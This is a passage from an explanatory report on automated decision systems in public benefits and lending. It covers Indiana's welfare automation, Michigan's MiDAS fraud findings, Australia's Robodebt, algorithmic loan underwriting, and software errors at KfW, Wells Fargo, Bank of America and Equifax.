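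The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose two counties each start with 1,000 recipients. A year later, the county with caseworkers has 1,100 and the automated one has 935. The automated county's enrollment has fallen by only 6.5 percent, but it is 15 percent below the 1,100 it would have reached at the other county's growth rate. The comparison depends on the assumption that enrollment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the new system. SNAP enrollment had moved in parallel for the previous 18 years, even though the automated counties were poorer and more rural.

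The economists used records on nearly three million recipients. Their estimates for the automated counties, relative to the others, were:

| | SNAP | TANF | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrollment one year after the switch | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Average over three years | −10% | −19% | −3% |
| Enrollment six years after the switch | −3% | No difference | −2% |
| Change in the share of recipients leaving each month (percentage points) | +0.74 | +1.05 | +0.04 |

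The Medicaid estimates are the least certain. The three-year average for individuals is only marginally significant, and it loses significance under a stricter test that groups counties automated at the same time. The six-year SNAP figure isn't statistically significant.

TANF enrollment may have fallen most because TANF recipients had to send in paperwork most often, or because they were the least able to cope with the new system. To separate the two explanations, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been getting all three benefits before the rollout. Over three years, this group's TANF enrollment fell by 11.5 percent and its SNAP enrollment by 4.2 percent, while its Medicaid enrollment hardly changed. Since the same people had been in all three programs, the difference must have come mostly from the programs' procedures.

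The new system affected applicants and existing recipients differently. People who left SNAP in the automated counties had 7.9 percent lower past incomes than expected from the comparison, and were 5.1 percent more likely to live in a household with a disabled member, so the renewal process was removing needier people. But new SNAP recipients were also poorer than expected, which suggests that better-off applicants were giving up or getting turned down. The two effects partly canceled out, and the people who remained on SNAP were slightly needier on average than before, so someone who looked only at that average would have thought the system was well targeted.

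Some of the people who lost benefits were probably ineligible. SNAP overpayments in Indiana fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, which gives some support to the state's claims about reducing fraud and error. But that comparison covers all of Indiana, including the counties that never switched. The study does not show how many of the people who lost benefits were eligible, so the fall in enrollment cannot be used as a count of wrong denials.

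The study accounts fairly well for the recession. Unemployment followed similar paths in both groups of counties, and comparisons with neighboring counties in other states gave similar results. The study provides less evidence about big cities, because Indianapolis never switched. It also can't rule out that the project drew staff or attention away from the unautomated counties, in which case the true losses were larger than estimated.

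In *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime*, Bhardwaj and Tabak used the same rollout and found that losing benefits also led to more debts in collection, more bankruptcies and lower credit scores.

### Software or the missing caseworker

The automated counties lost their assigned caseworkers when they got the scanners, the task queue and the call centers, so the study cannot separate the effects of these changes. Contractors took over much of the staff in early 2007, and IBM was supposed to help process applications in every county, including those still using the old procedures. The gap between counties therefore probably reflects the new workflow more than the switch to a private employer.

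The technology clearly caused some of the harm. The platform had glitches, and changes of address were slow to reach the database that eligibility staff used, so letters went to old addresses and calls to old numbers. But local offices surely lost papers and recorded addresses wrongly before 2007 too. Back then, a caseworker who knew the family could notice the mistake and fix it. Under the new system, the family had to work out what had gone wrong from a letter that did not identify the mistake.

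For that reason, losing the caseworker seems to have done more damage than the software's errors. Programs that required paperwork more often had larger losses, which fits this explanation, but a scanning system that lost documents at a steady rate could also explain the pattern. The recovery doesn't distinguish between these explanations either. SNAP enrollment began to rebound around the time of the corrective plan, when IBM had added staff but the state had not yet returned decisions to local offices, and the rebound slowed after the contract ended.

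The vague denial letters were a separate problem. The agency recorded which documents it had requested from each applicant and which it had received, so it could have listed the missing ones without a caseworker's help. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2012, more than two years after Indiana had dropped IBM's system, the ACLU's lawyer told the Indianapolis Business Journal that the problem persisted.

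## Automated fraud findings and debts in Michigan and Australia, 2013–2026

Indiana's system mostly affected people applying for benefits or trying to renew them. Michigan and Australia used computers to reopen benefits they had already paid, conclude that recipients had earned more than they reported, and demand the money back. Both governments often spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter or a year and wrongly treated the average as what the person had earned in a particular week or fortnight.

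Michigan also treated many of the discrepancies as fraud. When the state reviewed the fraud findings its computer had made alone, it reversed 85 percent of them. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Unemployment insurance pays a weekly benefit to people who have lost their jobs. US states run it under federal rules, and recipients must report any wages they earn. In 2011 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired a software company, FAST Enterprises, to replace its 30-year-old mainframe. The new system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), cost $47 million and started in October 2013. For the next 22 months it could decide by itself that a claimant had committed fraud.

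Five claimants later sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), set out how the system worked:

1. The software compared a claimant's file with what employers had reported and flagged discrepancies, such as wages for a period when the claimant was receiving benefits.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper mail had 14.
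3. If no answer arrived in time, the software found that the claimant had knowingly lied or concealed information. Some answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.
4. It issued notices that ended any current benefits and demanded repayment plus a penalty. The penalty was twice the overpayment, or four times for overpayments of $500 or more.
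5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the software sent a bill with interest and then had the federal and state tax authorities intercept the claimant's refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

The agency wrote the rules as "logic trees," fixed sequences of if/then questions, and FAST turned them into code. A false statement is fraud only if the person meant to deceive, but the code could not assess intent and used a missing reply in place of evidence of it.

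People had many innocent reasons not to reply. The questionnaire asked whether they had intentionally given false information but did not say why the agency suspected them, according to vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. It also did not warn them that the agency would treat silence as fraud. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so some questionnaires went to online accounts people no longer used.

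Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff named in the case, stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, an examiner opened a fraud case because her former employer said she had quit, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer. In May 2015 the system issued a demand for repayment of $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo said she had not known about the questionnaire. She also admitted she had deleted emails from the agency and left its letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits.

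A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had urged the agency to change a culture in which employees hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. But CSG also recommended that the questionnaire state clearly that it concerned fraud, and that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software but not to agree with it, so even this plan made it easier to accept an accusation than to reject one. The agency left out the clearer wording and let the software make many of the decisions without an examiner.

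### Spreading a quarter's wages over 13 weeks

Employers reported wages to the state quarterly, but benefits depend on weekly earnings. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job and collects benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer correctly reports $6,000. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is about $462 a week, so she appears to have earned wages in the seven weeks for which she truthfully reported none.

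CSG had recommended spreading the wages this way when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. But the average is accurate only for someone who earned about the same every week, so it was most likely to be wrong for typical claimants, who had just stopped earning.

A notice to another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, said that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in the spring of 2014 and that the agency had overpaid her by exactly $362 each week. The overpayments totaled $4,706, and the penalty added $18,824. Cole argued that income spreading had produced the figures. However, she later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy, which makes her case a less clear example.

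### Records that MiDAS could not read

Some claimants had given the agency the right information, but MiDAS did not have it. The Detroit Free Press obtained internal records and appeal decisions that pointed to trouble transferring data from the old mainframe. Government Technology republished the report as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, told the agency that he quit his job in August 2013, and it denied him benefits for that reason. MiDAS still generated a fraud finding against him. In April 2014 a judge threw out the finding, blaming a "glitch" in the new system, and the agency's representative conceded that Kester had done nothing wrong.

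Paper documents also caused problems, as they had in Indiana. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a document system that MiDAS could not read. A judge reversed the fraud finding against him in January 2015. CSG had reported in September 2014 that the scanning software was not fully integrated with MiDAS, and that the documents behind older cases were often no longer available, which made those cases hard even for employees to resolve. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had lost data in the transfer.

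### What the 93 percent and 47.5 percent figures measure

The agency reviewed its fraud findings in stages and announced several reversal rates. Michigan Public's *State review* reported the first and best known, 93 percent. The second comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the last two come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

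| Review | Cases reviewed | Who made the original finding | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | More than 20,000 | Computer alone | 93% |
| To May 2017 | 14,454 | Computer flagged the case, with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | 40,195 | Computer alone | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | 22,589 | Computer started the case, then referred it to an investigator | 44% |

At that point, the agency had reviewed only about half of the roughly 28,000 cases to which the 47.5 percent figure is often applied. The groups also changed size. In May 2017 the agency counted roughly 50,000 cases in total, and by August it had reviewed 62,784. If the August total for fully automated cases includes those from 2016, the agency must have reversed about three-quarters of the ones it added later.

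Together, the August figures imply that the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent. That count excludes 4,955 cases already resolved through appeals. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Income spreading accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in the staff-involved group, or about a third of all the cases the agency had reviewed in that group. In another 15 percent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 percent it considered information that had arrived after the original decision, and in 5 percent it found that it had never overpaid the claimant.

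Employees had not caught these errors partly because they followed the same policies and logic trees as the computer, so an unanswered questionnaire led to a fraud finding whether a person or the computer handled the case. Employees also did little in some cases. In the case of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, an employee opened the files, and automatic steps, which MiDAS labeled "batch," then took each finding from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still testified that an examiner had made the decisions.

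The gap between 85 and 44 percent suggests that investigators prevented some wrong findings. It may overstate the effect of human review, because the cases that reached investigators may have had stronger evidence from the start.

People whose fraud findings were reversed may still have owed money. The agency said that in most of these cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't, so some people who had worked while collecting benefits were probably cleared for lack of evidence. The 93 percent is therefore best understood as the share of fraud accusations that the agency could not support, which is still a very high failure rate for a system that quintupled people's debts.

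### The audits and the federal rule

In February 2016, the state's Auditor General published an audit, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)*. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, judges had upheld the agency in 8 percent of appeals over alleged misrepresentation, compared with 21 percent of other appeals. Judges modified or sent back some of the remaining misrepresentation cases, so claimants did not win all of them outright.

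The agency's 2017 review also reversed most of the fraud findings against people who had never appealed. Appeals alone can exaggerate the error rate, because people with a good defense are more likely to appeal. In April 2016, a second audit concluded that the agency had to explain its fraud accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

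The federal government had meanwhile told every state that employees must decide whether a claimant committed fraud. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), usually called UIPL 01-16, explains that when a claimant and an employer disagree, someone has to judge who is credible and what the claimant intended, which an automated system is not allowed to do. A state cannot find an overpayment based only on a match between two databases. It must first investigate, tell the claimant about the conflicting information and allow time for a reply. The department still lists the letter as active.

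The U.S. Department of Labor's *Attachment to UIPL No. 01-16, Change 1*, a later set of questions and answers, covers claimants' silence and the averaging of wages. If a claimant ignores a request for information, a state may stop current payments after proper warning, but the silence does not prove that earlier payments were wrong. Quarterly wages alone are not enough to establish an overpayment in a particular week. A state may spread pay over a pay period of up to a month, but only after trying again to get the weekly figures and giving the claimant a chance to dispute the result.

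The department does allow a computer to issue an overpayment decision that does not allege fraud if the claimant received proper notice and did not reply, and if the state has enough information from the employer or another source to calculate the amount for each week. Michigan could therefore have lawfully automated part of this work if it had claimants' actual weekly wages.

### How Michigan's officials defended the system

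Sharon Moffet-Massey, who ran the agency from April 2014, turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after employees told her the system was finding fraud too often. But she did not accept that the practice had been illegal, saying it was unprecedented and her staff had no reason to think federal rules prohibited it. In September 2015 a Labor Department official warned her that an automated system could not decide fraud cases. She replied that employees had spent "countless hours" on the regulations and manuals and had found no such limit, according to a second opinion in the Cahoo case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

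UIPL 01-16 came out only that October, which makes her position easier to understand. But the department presented the letter as a reminder of existing law, and the duty to hear the claimant's side was much older. That duty is hard to reconcile with a rule that treated an unanswered form as proof of deceit.

Stephen Geskey, the agency's policy head, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded." He also drafted the letter in which the agency later defended automatic decisions to the department. The contractors said the agency was responsible because FAST had coded rules that the agency gave it and CSG had no authority to set policy. The judge found enough evidence of both companies' involvement to let the claims against them continue.

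Claimants had also agreed to keep their addresses current or to check their online accounts, and failures to do so help explain why people missed the notices. Mendyk, for example, had moved without updating her address. She also admitted reporting the wrong wages, though she said it was a mistake. These lapses don't show that anyone intended to cheat, which was what the state had accused them of.

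Michigan Public reported that the fund that collected penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. This meant that the agency's mistakes did not appear as a loss in the state's accounts, though it doesn't show that officials wanted false accusations.

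### The lawsuits

In the settlement of an early federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review its fraud findings. Michigan also passed a law prohibiting fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies.

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before it had resolved the protest. In September 2015 it declared its own findings "null and void," and it later returned the money.

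Bauserman and others sued for damages on top of the refunds. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court voted four to three to let the suit proceed. The majority held that people can sue the state for money when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution and no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right to sue. The third would have kept an older test and denied damages in this case. The state later settled.

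The Cahoo plaintiffs did less well against the officials. In 2019 a federal appeals court let their claim proceed because they alleged that the state had cut off benefits without a hearing. By 2023 the trial judge had refused to let them represent a larger class, and the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had stopped collecting benefits before the agency accused them. They had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took their money. In FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the appeals court ruled that no earlier decision had clearly made this unlawful, so Moffet-Massey and Geskey were immune from damages. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

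Both cases concerned the same system. The Michigan court had to decide whether the state itself could owe damages if the claimants proved their allegations, and the federal court whether two individuals should have known they were breaking the law.

### Missing penalties and a new system

MiDAS later had the opposite problem and failed to charge penalties when it should have. State auditors reported in 2023 that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had not assessed fraud penalties accurately. The agency partly agreed in its reply, *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023). It had never programmed MiDAS to charge the required penalties on the federal unemployment programs that Congress created during the Covid-19 pandemic. The agency explained that weekly claims had peaked at 77 times the normal level and that programming MiDAS to decide on new kinds of fraud would have slowed payments.

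A separate programming error was much more expensive. From April 5 to May 19, 2020, MiDAS could pay a new claim on the day someone filed it, before the fraud-screening software had checked it. An outside report estimated that $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion went to claims that probably involved impostors, almost all of it in the first 90 days of the pandemic. The error was systematic, as was the one that led MiDAS to accuse thousands of people without evidence in 2014.

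In November 2022, the agency chose a contractor to replace MiDAS. The consulting firm Deloitte built the new system, MiUI. The agency closed its website, telephone lines and local offices for a week while it transferred claimants' records, according to *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (Briscoe, 2026). MiUI opened on November 9, 2026. Officials say they want to automate routine work so that employees can give complicated claims more attention (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*).

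The Daily Press article *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reported that, after the transfer, some people might receive notices that they had been late to certify, meaning to confirm that they were still eligible for benefits. The shutdown or a switch from fortnightly to weekly certification could have caused the delay. The agency asked people to answer any questionnaires promptly, but said it would review each case individually and excuse most delays.

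### Robodebt

Australia's scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. The government compared the annual incomes in its tax records with the earnings that people on benefits had reported every fortnight. If the two seemed to differ, it asked the person to explain why. If the person couldn't, it often divided the annual income by the number of fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses his job and spends the other half on benefits with no pay. He earns A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights.

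| | Actual pay per fortnight | Pay after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights, not on benefits | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Last 13 fortnights, on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |

He correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the average makes it look as if he hid A$1,000 every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the government would conclude that it had overpaid him by A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all, although he owed nothing.

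Averaging can also favor the recipient. If the same man had worked secretly while on benefits and earned nothing during the rest of the year, the average would understate his real debt by more than half. The average would be correct if he had earned the same amount every fortnight. The annual total cannot show which of these happened, so on its own it is a reason to ask for payslips but not evidence of a debt.

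From 2017, members of the tribunal that reviews Australian government decisions ruled in individual cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings or apply them to other cases. In November 2019, it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023 as unfair and illegal.

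Officials had argued that the government had used averaging for years and that recipients could correct the figures before they had to pay. Ministers also said they had relied on advice that the scheme needed no new law. Averaging was an old practice, but it became much more dangerous when the government went from using it occasionally to using it on a large scale with little checking by staff. The chance to correct the figures did little to help people who no longer had payslips from several years earlier.

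The government agreed to pay more compensation in 2025, and a court approved the settlement in June 2026. It was the largest class action settlement in Australian history and brought the total cost of the scheme to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people are due to receive money. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government planned to exempt the payments from tax and from income tests. Counting them as income could have reduced the victims' current benefits. Parliament passed the bill for these exemptions in September 2026, according to *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) on OPAX, a website that tracks legislation.

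### Who had to prove what

Australia averaged people's income over as much as a year, while Michigan averaged it over a quarter. The Australian method was cruder because people are more likely to start or lose a job over a longer period. Michigan imposed harsher consequences, adding a fraud finding and a penalty of up to four times the alleged overpayment.

In both places, the government moved the burden of proof to the recipient. An agency normally has to show that it overpaid someone before demanding the money back. Under these schemes, it could start with a discrepancy and leave the recipient to disprove the debt, often years later. The employer was more likely than the recipient to have the payroll records, and a government agency could get them more easily than a former employee could.

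Michigan now needs a weekly breakdown of earnings to prove that someone deliberately hid wages. This requirement protects people who lost a job mid-quarter, but it also makes some real fraud impossible to prove. The agency told the auditors in 2023 that it could not establish intentional misrepresentation when employers ignored its requests for weekly payroll records, even if its director had personally pressed them to respond.

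## Lending and banking decisions made without staff, 2008–2026

While Michigan and Australia used computers to question payments they had already made, some lenders used them to make new loans from start to finish. The mortgage programs of the 1990s had left refusals and most of the paperwork to staff. By 2026 an American could apply for a personal loan online, prove her identity, sign the contract and receive the money without any employee handling her application.

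In a large randomized experiment in car lending, loans decided by a formula earned more than those decided by human underwriters, and fewer went bad. But during the Covid-19 pandemic, automated car lending seems to have done worse than human underwriting. Some failures at banks and credit bureaus had little to do with predicting default, such as a payment of about €319 million to Lehman Brothers on the day it went bankrupt.

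### A personal loan from request to funding

Upstart, a California company founded in 2012, runs an online marketplace through which more than 100 banks and credit unions make loans. According to Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), a personal loan goes through roughly these steps:

1. The applicant enters her details and asks for a rate.
2. The software applies the lender's fixed limits, such as a minimum credit score or a maximum ratio of debt to income.
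3. If she passes, a model estimates how likely she is to default in each period of the loan, and how likely she is to pay it off early.
4. A pricing engine combines these estimates with the lender's target return and its maximum interest rate.
5. The applicant picks an offer and supplies information to verify her identity and income. Other models estimate the risk that she has misrepresented either one, or that she is taking out several loans at once.
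6. She reads the disclosures and accepts the contract, and the lender sends the money.

Most refusals happen at the second step, which applies limits chosen by the lender's own staff. These limits work much like the knockout rules of older mortgage underwriting. A person who applies through a company known for artificial intelligence can therefore be refused under a bank's simple rule before the model evaluates her application.

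The pricing step can also end in a refusal. Suppose a lender wants a 10 percent return on a one-year loan of $1,000, repaid in a single payment, and expects to recover nothing from borrowers who default. If the model puts an applicant's chance of default at 5 percent, the lender has to charge about 15.8 percent interest, because 95 percent of $1,158 is $1,100. At a 20 percent chance of default, it would need to charge 37.5 percent. The highest rate on Upstart's personal loans is 35.99 percent, so an applicant with that risk would get no offer. Real loans have monthly payments, so the model needs an estimate for each period. Early repayment matters because it reduces the interest the lender collects.

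Upstart's model is far larger than a traditional scorecard. It used 23 variables at the end of 2014 and more than 2,500 at the end of 2025, by which time Upstart had trained it on nearly 104 million repayment events. The variables cover credit history, employment, education, bank transactions and how the applicant interacts with the application form. An internal study found that the model approved 43 percent more borrowers than a traditional model based on credit scores, at average rates a third lower. The size of this advantage is uncertain because Upstart tested its own product and chose the model to compare it with.

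Staff still handle the exceptions. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) reports that 91 percent of loans in the first half of 2026 were completed without the company's employees. In the second quarter, the company spent $52.6 million on verifying borrowers and servicing loans, including the pay of the people who do this work.

Whoever ends up owning a loan loses money if it was approved by mistake. Institutional investors bought 61 percent of the lending on Upstart's marketplace in the first half of 2026, the lenders kept or bought 31 percent, and Upstart held the rest. Upstart may have to buy a loan back if, for example, the borrower used a stolen identity or the loan did not match what Upstart had promised the investor. It paid $22.6 million under such obligations in the second quarter, up from an immaterial amount a year earlier. The obligations cover several kinds of problem, so the increase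 does not show that fraud rose.

The model's predictions have also been wrong at times. Upstart expected its personal loans from the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2024, and from the fourth quarter of 2024, to return less than their targets. It expected the other groups of loans made up to early 2026 to meet theirs. The company attributes the improvement to more cautious underwriting, a steadier economy and better models.

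### Two million car loan applications

An American car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, report that the lender assigned applications at random, each with a 50 percent chance of going to the software. It assigned about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships this way, and they led to roughly 140,000 loans. Random assignment gave the software and the underwriters similar applicants, so comparing their loans can show whether software makes better decisions. Comparing Upstart's borrowers with a traditional bank's would not show this, because different people apply to each.

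The lender buys its loans from car dealers. A dealer sends a customer's application to several lenders, which bid for the loan, so an underwriter has to set a rate high enough to cover the risk but low enough to win. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own rate. According to Jansen and colleagues, the automated system put the borrower's risk factors into an equation that the lender had estimated by regression, a standard statistical method.

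The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 percent on the money invested, and the software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative improvement of 10.2 percent. The software's loans were also 1.6 points less likely to default, a relative drop of 6.8 percent, even though their interest rates were about 0.44 points higher. That difference costs a borrower around $44 a year for every $10,000 owed. Part of the lender's gain therefore came from charging customers more, but higher prices alone would not explain fewer defaults.

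The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters' results got much worse as the loans became riskier and more complex, while the software's stayed fairly stable. This contradicts a common argument for keeping underwriters, that they are most useful for borrowers with unusual or troubled finances.

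However, the underwriters may have been pursuing a slightly different goal. For high-risk borrowers, loans above 125 percent of the car's value ($12,500 on a $10,000 car) needed an exception and a higher rate. Human underwriters made an unusual number of risky loans just below this limit, where they could offer a low rate and still follow the guidelines. Among loans just below the limit, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower for the software's loans than for the underwriters'.

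Indarte (2021), in comments also titled *Rise of the Machines*, points out that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. Someone paid per contract has a reason to underprice a risky loan. Complex loans might also be easier to manipulate, so the underwriters' poor results on them might reflect their pay as well as their ability. The experiment compares software with people working under one pay scheme, which a lender could have changed.

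Indarte also wanted data on the applications that the lender rejected, which the researchers did not have. Random assignment makes the two pools of applications comparable, but without the rejected applications the researchers could not fully check that the lottery had worked, or separate the choice of borrowers from the pricing. This may not matter much to a lender, since choosing borrowers is part of an underwriter's job.

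Another limitation is that most of the loans had not reached the end of their term, so the researchers had to estimate future payments and defaults. But the software's advantage was nearly the same on the about 18,900 loans that had, with profit 2.5 points higher and a default rate 1.7 points lower, so the main result does not depend on the estimates. The result is also stronger evidence than Freddie Mac's test of its mortgage software, which used a much smaller set of loans that a lender had already approved.

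The results may not apply to every type of loan. Indarte suggests that software might do worse on small-business loans, where a loan officer can learn things not in the credit file. Borrowers may also treat a car loan differently from a mortgage, because they need the car to get to work.

### What happened in the pandemic

The experiment took place in a stable economy. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) looked at car loans made before and after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many borrowers suddenly lost their income and past repayments became a poorer guide to future ones.

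Lenders had not assigned these loans at random, so Khoei used the fact that some lenders automate a much larger share of loans above a certain credit score. Borrowers a few points above and below that cutoff are nearly the same risk, but those above it are more likely to get an automatic decision. A difference in defaults right at the cutoff therefore probably comes from the method of underwriting.

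Khoei found no significant difference in defaults before the pandemic. This is consistent with the experiment, because these cutoffs were at fairly high credit scores, where people and software had performed about equally. After the pandemic began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to those on loans people had approved. The underwriters had apparently become more careful. Their loans were smaller and shorter than the automated ones, and covered less of the car's value. Khoei suggests that they also gave less weight to credit scores inflated by payment relief, and anticipated layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest.

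A second comparison, between fully automated lenders and lenders that used both methods, had a similar result. The extra defaults were concentrated among borrowers with lower incomes and credit scores, and among those who borrowed more relative to the car's value. In the experiment, software had its largest advantage on broadly the same kinds of loans.

Both findings can be right. A formula based on past loans applies past experience more consistently than people do, which helps only while the past is a good guide. Khoei's evidence is less direct than a randomized experiment. Lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans during the pandemic, which may account for some of the defaults, and fully automated lenders could differ from the others in ways unrelated to underwriting. The results also depend on how quickly lenders updated their models. A manager who lowered the maximum loan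 size in the software in March 2020 could have done much of what the underwriters did.

Lenders that used both automated and manual underwriting could not quickly switch back to manual decisions during the pandemic, and sent only modestly more loans to human underwriters. Their existing underwriters were busy, and hiring and training others took time.

### KfW pays a bankrupt bank

On September 15, 2008, the German state-owned development bank KfW sent Lehman Brothers about €319 million under a currency swap, an agreement to exchange euros for dollars. Lehman filed for bankruptcy that day, and KfW did not receive the dollars.

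KfW said the payment was automatic and blamed a technical mistake, but the software appears to have worked as intended by paying a valid obligation on its due date. Lehman's troubles had been in the news all weekend, and nobody at KfW stopped the payment in time. A clerk sending the money by hand might also have missed the news, but would have had a chance to ask whether Lehman could still pay its side.

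KfW suspended two members of its management board and became one of Lehman's many creditors. The German press called it the country's dumbest bank.

### Wells Fargo's modification tool

A homeowner who falls behind on a mortgage can ask the bank for a modification, such as a lower interest rate or a longer term. Wells Fargo used a software tool to help determine who qualified. The tool miscalculated one of its inputs, the maximum attorneys' fees for a foreclosure, so some people who should have qualified did not.

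Wells Fargo disclosed the error in a quarterly filing in August 2018. It said the error had affected customers in the foreclosure process from April 2010 until October 2015, when the bank corrected it. About 625 of them had wrongly been denied a modification or not been offered one, and about 400 of those had lost their homes. Three months later the bank reported related errors, some of which had lasted until April 2018, and raised the totals to about 870 customers and 545 completed foreclosures.

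The bank apologized and initially set aside $8 million to compensate customers. That is less than $13,000 for each of the original 625, which seems low for people who may have lost a house. Former homeowners sued, and the bank later paid more to settle.

In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion for failings in car loans, mortgages and bank accounts. The bureau found that the bank had improperly denied thousands of mortgage modifications and had known of the problem for years before dealing with it. This finding covered more than the fee calculation, so the bureau's number isn't directly comparable with the bank's count of 870.

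A mistaken denial would have been hard for an employee to spot, because the fee was one figure in a longer calculation and a wrongly denied borrower looked like one who did not qualify.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America issued the prepaid cards on which 12 states paid unemployment benefits. Criminals stole from these programs on a very large scale by applying in other people's names and by draining real recipients' cards. US law requires a bank to investigate when a cardholder reports a payment she did not make.

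In the fall of 2020 the bank began running these reports through an automatic filter that looked for signs of fraud by the cardholder. If the filter flagged a report, the bank rejected the claim and often froze the card, without the investigation the law required. People who had lost benefits to a thief could lose access to what was left. Many spent hours on the phone trying to reach someone who could unfreeze the account. California said the bank had frozen about 350,000 cards in the state by late 2020, though the bank froze cards for several reasons and criminals did hold some of them.

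Cardholders sued, and in June 2021 the bank agreed to a court order that stopped it from rejecting claims based on the filter alone. In July 2022 the CFPB fined it $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank also had to compensate people whose claims it had denied because of the filter and offer them individual reviews. The CFPB expected the compensation to total hundreds of millions of dollars.

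Bank of America did not admit wrongdoing. It pointed out that the government had acknowledged unprecedented fraud in the expanded benefit programs, and that states had approved the illegitimate applicants. This fairly described the bank's problem and explains why it needed a filter, but it does not justify rejecting a claim because of a flag alone. Michigan's unemployment agency had made a similar mistake when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

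### Equifax sends out the wrong scores

Equifax is one of the three large US credit bureaus, which collect records of people's debts and sell reports and scores to lenders. From March 17 to April 6, 2022, a coding error caused one of its older servers to miscalculate some figures used in credit scores, such as the age of a person's oldest account or the number of recent credit inquiries.

The Wall Street Journal reported that August that Equifax had sent lenders wrong scores on millions of people. Equifax replied that most scores had not changed and that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. It also said that the underlying credit reports were correct and that a change in score did not necessarily change a lender's decision.

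The effect of a credit score error depends on how close the person is to a lender's cutoff. A 25-point error makes no difference to someone far above the cutoff, while a much smaller one can lead to a denial for someone near it. A Florida woman who sued Equifax said that her score had been wrong by 130 points and that she had lost a car loan because of it. The error could also get someone a loan on better terms than her record justified.

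Equifax corrected the code, told lenders about the error and said it was speeding up its move to newer computers. In January 2025 the CFPB fined the company $15 million, mainly for failing to investigate consumers' disputes properly, and included the faulty scores among its findings.

None of the lenders had made a mistake in their own systems. A lender that automatically rejected everyone with a credit score below 620 would have applied its rule correctly to a wrong score.

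### When a score counts as the decision

Equifax's defense assumes that the bureau supplies a number and the lender decides. European law no longer always separates the two.

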